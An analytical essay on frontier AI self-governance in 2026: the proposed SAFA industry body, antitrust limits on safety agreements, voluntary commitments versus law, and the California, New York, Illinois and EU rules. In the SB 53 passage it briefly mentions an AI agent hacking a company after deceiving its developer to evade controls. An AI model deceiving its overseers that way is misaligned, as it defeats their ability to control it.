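According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies have been planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and wanted to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight.

As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made. That could remedy a weakness in the White House commitments of 2023, which were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,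 a US government body that some members think has too few resources for the job.

Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment, and the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. The two main schemes of 2026 therefore cover different companies, and the more demanding one covers fewer. By early December, the three founders had apparently not announced a launch or a chief executive.

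The plan for SAFA is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers and is funded by them. FINRA has two sources of power that SAFA would lack. Brokers generally have to belong to it to deal with the public, so expulsion can end a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, also approves FINRA's rules and can review its punishments.

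| | White House accord | SAFA, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six companies | Three founders, others undecided | Nearly all brokers that deal with the US public |
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | Yes | Only by giving up that business |
| Government's role | A task force that cannot compel anyone | None | Supervision by the SEC |
| Penalties | None | Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found none set out | Fines, suspension and expulsion |

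FINRA's history gives some hope to people who want SAFA to grow, because its predecessor began in 1939 with voluntary membership and Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. But Congress had let members sell securities to each other at a discount while charging non-members the same price as the public, so a broker that stayed out could hardly compete in some kinds of business. SAFA would have no comparable privilege to offer unless governments or large customers decided to buy only from its members.

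Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did include such a step in his July proposal for a body like FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the process was shown to work, developers would have to take part to offer their models in the United States. The founders also wanted federal oversight originally, and planned to go ahead without it only after the White House's draft order stalled.

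### Open models, Chinese developers and newcomers

Even a compulsory American scheme might not reach everyone who matters. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't monitor how people use the model, restore safeguards that people remove, or take the model back. Most of the accord's first layer assumes that the developer still controls the model, so a scheme has to apply nearly all its requirements to an open model before release.

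Developers outside a scheme also limit how long its members can hold back. Suppose the members have a lead of L months. If they slow to a fraction v of their old speed and outsiders carry on as before, the outsiders catch up after L/(1 − v) months:

| Members' speed | Time until outsiders catch up from 3 months behind | From 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the old speed | 30 months | 60 months |
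| 75% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| Full pause | 3 months | 6 months |

Members of a scheme could therefore keep up a small reduction in speed for years before outsiders caught up, while a pause would use up their lead almost at once. These estimates may be too pessimistic. The leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead may be larger than it appears. Outsiders also learn a lot by copying the leaders, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. But members might abandon the scheme well before their rivals caught up.

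For misuse, the gap between closed models and downloadable ones determines how much warning the public gets. If a closed model becomes good at finding flaws in software, its developer can restrict that ability and help others repair their systems. If the gap is six months, they have about that long before criminals can download an equally capable model.

Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but didn't publish a framework by the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought these promises were converging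 with those of Western companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with limits for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

The American and Chinese schemes are not linked. A Chinese pledge can reassure an American developer only if somebody both sides trust can check it, and neither the accord nor SAFA provides for such checks. An American body may also struggle to win acceptance abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even allied governments in Europe and Asia to hesitate before letting an organisation funded by American companies set international standards.

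New developers can also disrupt a scheme. xAI was founded in 2023, and three years later its owner signed the accord alongside the head of Google. Defining members by what their models can do, as SAFA reportedly intends, would bring in a newcomer once it became dangerous, whereas a list of names would include it only if it volunteered.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

A scheme that included every important rival could still be unlawful, because the law generally forbids competitors to agree not to compete. They may lawfully share an opinion or make the same decision independently, so anyone who sued the developers over a slowdown would need evidence of an agreement. Public statements could be used as evidence. Outside the White House in September, Huang described developers as "moving together as one", according to Duball, and a lawyer trying to prove an agreement would probably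 quote that. A developer that publicly offered to slow down if named rivals did the same would take a bigger risk, because a rival that accepted would come close to making an agreement with it.

Courts treat an agreement on how fast models may improve differently from a shared safety standard. Agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output are usually illegal whatever their purpose, but courts normally weigh a product standard's benefits against any harm to competition. A shared test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks lets customers compare models, and each developer can still try to pass it sooner or more cheaply than its rivals. If developers instead agree to limit the pace of improvement, customers lose the competition that gives them better models.

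Such an agreement may be unlawful even if its purpose is to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that believing competition is itself harmful is no defence. AI developers defending an agreement to slow down would make much the same argument, that competition leads them to neglect safety.

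Legal suspicion of agreements between competitors is justified, because companies can also agree to avoid spending money on safety. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting it. AI developers might similarly use an agreed level of safeguards to stop any of them from offering more.

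Most of SAFA's reported functions look relatively safe legally. Test methods, accident reports and auditor qualifications are ordinary work for a standards body. A 30-day review before release is less clear-cut, but each developer could still choose when to submit its model. A shared limit on computing power or a common release date would be much riskier.

Punishing outsiders would also be legally risky. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and refused to say why. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. SAFA would have no federal supervisor at all, so its members might find it hard to defend a joint refusal to deal with a developer that failed its tests. At a minimum, SAFA would need to publish its criteria and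 give the developer a fair hearing.

Competitors run fairly little legal risk when they share information that gives each of them confidence in the others, and in an assurance game that can be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma they also need to limit speed or punish cheats. Agreements between private companies are most likely to break the law when they do these things, which is a problem for voluntary schemes meant to slow the race.

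In September Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver that would let developers cooperate on safety. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that companies could take Trump's signature on the accord as a sign that federal enforcers would not act against them. That would protect them only partly. A president can influence whether the government sues, but private customers can sue too, and may recover three times their losses if they win. Only Congress can rule out private suits, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

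Regulators could publish guidance that makes companies more confident about joint testing without permitting them to restrict output. Companies are also free to lobby together for a law, even one that restricts competition, so they may ask Congress to impose a limit on the pace of AI development that they would be unwise to agree on among themselves.

### Whether standards would protect the leaders

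Smaller companies worry that the leaders will write rules to suit themselves. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA would make it harder for newcomers to compete and give developers of open models little say in its standards.

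This has happened in other industries. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. They argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, which let them present a commercial interest as a concern for safety. A maker of plastic conduit sued one of the steel companies, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). If SAFA's founders were its only members, they could win such a vote without recruiting anyone.

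Rules can also favour large companies without anybody intending it. A $1 million audit is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $10 million.

The usual reply is that a small company with ordinary models shouldn't need the audit. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would exempt most newcomers. SAFA would reportedly use one, which counts in its favour. Hassabis also argues that industry has to provide most of the money, because testing the most powerful models requires expensive experts and a lot of computing power. These are good reasons for the leading companies to pay, but not for them to set the threshold.

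FINRA deals with part of this problem by giving representatives of the public more seats on its board than the industry has. The Council on Foreign Relations would also let industry pay for shared testing equipment but have only neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe. SAFA could adopt both ideas without waiting for a law. Its founders would then find it harder to exclude a rival on a pretext and easier to defend failing one that deserved to fail.

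In Gan's model, catastrophe is much less likely when two developers race instead of three, which complicates the objection. Barriers to entry might therefore make the race safer even if the companies that built them wanted only to protect their profits. But that would be a reason to limit the number of frontier developers openly, through a public decision, not to let three of them choose who stays.

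## Whether voluntary schemes lead to binding law or delay it

Developers may ask for a law, but they can also use a voluntary scheme to avoid one. If people think developers are already behaving well, fewer people will campaign for regulation. But a voluntary practice can also show lawmakers that a rule is workable, and even supply its wording.

### Doing enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that regulate themselves to prevent a stricter law. A political campaign takes time and money, so people start one only if they expect to gain more from the law than they spend on winning it. If companies voluntarily provide most of what the law would, the remaining gain may be too small to justify a campaign.

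Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and winning it would cost the public $30 million. The public would come out $70 million ahead, so it campaigns. But if companies first adopt measures worth slightly more than $70 million, the law would add less than $30 million, and a campaign would no longer be worthwhile. The public is then slightly better off than if it had won the law. The companies also gain if the measures cost them less than obeying the law and fighting the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that self-regulation can leave everyone better off when the cost of the political fight is counted.

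The harder it is for the public to campaign for a law, the less companies need to offer to prevent it. If winning the law would cost the public $90 million, companies could prevent it with voluntary measures worth just over $10 million.

People also have to judge the measures correctly. If they think the measures are worth $70 million when the true figure is $20 million, they give up a campaign that would have left them $50 million better off. This is a serious problem for AI, because outsiders can see little of what developers do. A developer can also withdraw its promises after the campaign has ended, whereas a factory that has installed filters is more likely to keep them. Wildeford warns in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can withdraw their promises whenever they like and may suffer no consequences.

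Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since a well-organised public can campaign more easily. Companies reduced their releases more when membership was higher. This supports the idea that companies respond to political pressure, but members of conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbours, who can put pressure on a company in other ways. The result also doesn't show that the reductions prevented any laws.

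Some companies may even want a stricter law. Innes and Sam (2008) list several possible motives for reducing pollution voluntarily, and one is to encourage tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. Others are to avoid lawsuits, boycotts and frequent inspections.

### How a voluntary practice becomes a legal standard

Wildeford thinks voluntary commitments are often an early stage of regulation. Lawmakers find it hard to write good rules for a new and poorly understood technology, and a rule companies have already tried is less likely to backfire. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and these later became the basis of federal rules.

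A voluntary practice can also acquire legal force without a new law. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for a danger, a developer that skipped the test would find it harder to defend itself. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) compares this to medicine, where courts use the profession's own standards to decide whether a doctor is liable.

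Developers can't escape liability just because they all neglect the same precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Negligence law protects bystanders as well as customers, which reputation often does not do. But courts usually get involved only after someone has been harmed, and they may take years to decide what reasonable care required.

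### What three states have made compulsory

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a voluntary AI practice becoming law. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The law therefore makes frameworks compulsory. New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as the first state AI law to require independent audits.

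| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties |
| Published safety framework | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
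| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main duties in all three states apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell the authorities within 24 hours.

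These laws make it riskier for a developer to break its promises, because a state can fine it for violating its own framework. California can already do this; New York will be able to from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. But the developer still writes the framework, and under SB 53 it can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore still make a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company made its promise to pause conditional. The fines also give a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

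SB 53's penalties are small enough that the publicity may hurt more than the fine, since $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Developers also have to report fewer incidents than the term "critical safety incident" might suggest. If an AI agent hacks another company but injures nobody, its developer usually has to report it only if the agent deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

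Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach in SB 53 as a way to learn. Because companies know most about the technology, the law lets them design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. Singer and colleagues hope SB 53 will give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later.

Lawmakers were less successful when they asked for more than developers already did. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version cut both by at least 90%. Voluntary practice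 may therefore have made it easier both to pass a law and to settle for a weak one.

The audits in Illinois are an exception, because few developers had voluntarily undergone a thorough audit. Auditors will see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, whereas the White House accord doesn't require developers to publish anything. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

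OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups criticised it, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments answered some of Anthropic's concerns by clarifying auditors' qualifications and protecting confidential information. A company that already plans to hire auditors loses little if the law requires them, and gains if its rivals must hire them too.

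California can also make some voluntary federal standards binding. If a federal guidance document sets incident-reporting rules at least as strict as SB 53's, the state may let developers follow those rules instead. A developer that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal standard breaks state law. The accord wouldn't qualify, because its four layers of controls include no such rules.

### The European code of practice

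The European Union passed its law first and then offered companies a voluntary way to comply. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice explains how to meet those duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. They can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. TechInformed explains that a company that doesn't sign has to show in some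 other way that it is meeting its obligations. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's AI Code of Practice. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the early signatories.

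Fourteen months later, Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord. Meta's choices would fit a preference for agreements without penalties, but its objections to the code weren't only about safety, and it may simply have disliked the copyright rules.

### When an agreement takes the place of a law

The White House accord leaves open the possibility of a law but doesn't commit anyone to one. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its statement that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law. The accord includes no date for a law, no conditions that would make one necessary, and no promise that the companies would support one.

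President Trump presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and promised on the day of the signing that the government wouldn't limit AI development. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, because Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress couldn't agree on any. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete.

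The events before the signing fit the theory of Maxwell and colleagues quite well, since the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed a stronger regulator and then helped produce an agreement without penalties. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the agreement's measures. But Trump might have rejected a stronger regulator even without the accord, so we can't conclude that the accord prevented one.

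Earlier voluntary schemes didn't prevent regulation for long. California passed SB 53 about two years after the first companies made their commitments to the White House. By 2002, government rules covered most of the chemical industry's Responsible Care code. The code may have helped lawmakers, or they may have acted for other reasons, but it didn't persuade them that rules were unnecessary. Even a short delay could matter much more in AI, though, since the dangerous period in Gan's baseline model lasts only 18 months if developers race.

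The federal government may also try to weaken laws that states have already passed. Shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the White House issued an order threatening states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding over their AI laws. Wilson Sonsini reported in July 2026 that the federal government had not yet challenged the California or New York law, but thought Illinois's law was more vulnerable because of its audit requirement. If a court struck down the state laws, developers would be left with only their voluntary commitments.

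### How the threat of a law affects who joins

A company has the most reason to join a voluntary scheme when a law is likely without the scheme and unlikely with it. Suppose a scheme would cost each of six companies $20 million a year, while a law would cost each $60 million. If the scheme would reduce the chance of a law from 50 to 10 per cent, it would save each company an expected $24 million, which is more than the scheme costs.

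Each company would still prefer to stay out while the others join. If five members are enough to prevent the law, the sixth company can save $20 million by not joining. The threat of a law is therefore most effective when lawmakers make clear that they will act unless every important company joins.

If a change of government, for example, later cuts the chance of a law to 25 per cent, even a scheme that removed all the remaining risk would save each company only $15 million, less than the $20 million it costs. The companies would then have a reason to leave the scheme or do less under it. A voluntary scheme can therefore weaken when the public has already lost its best chance of replacing it with a law.

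A scheme may also be weak from the start because a stronger policy was never politically possible. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) studies agreements in which a government offers companies good publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier research had treated these agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Lyon shows that governments may instead use them as a weak substitute when political opposition rules out a tax. The White House ceremony similarly offered the AI companies good publicity, and Trump's promise not to limit AI development gave them little reason to fear a federal law if the accord failed.

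The European code avoids much of this problem because the law already exists. Suppose a company would spend $30 million to prove compliance without the code and $20 million to follow the code. Signing saves it $10 million whatever its rivals do, and this incentive lasts as long as the law is in force.

Passing a law that takes effect later can have a similar result. Illinois has given developers until 2028 to arrange their first compulsory audits, so a company that hires an auditor under the accord in December 2026 also gets a year of practice. If it later leaves the accord, Illinois will still require it to have an auditor.
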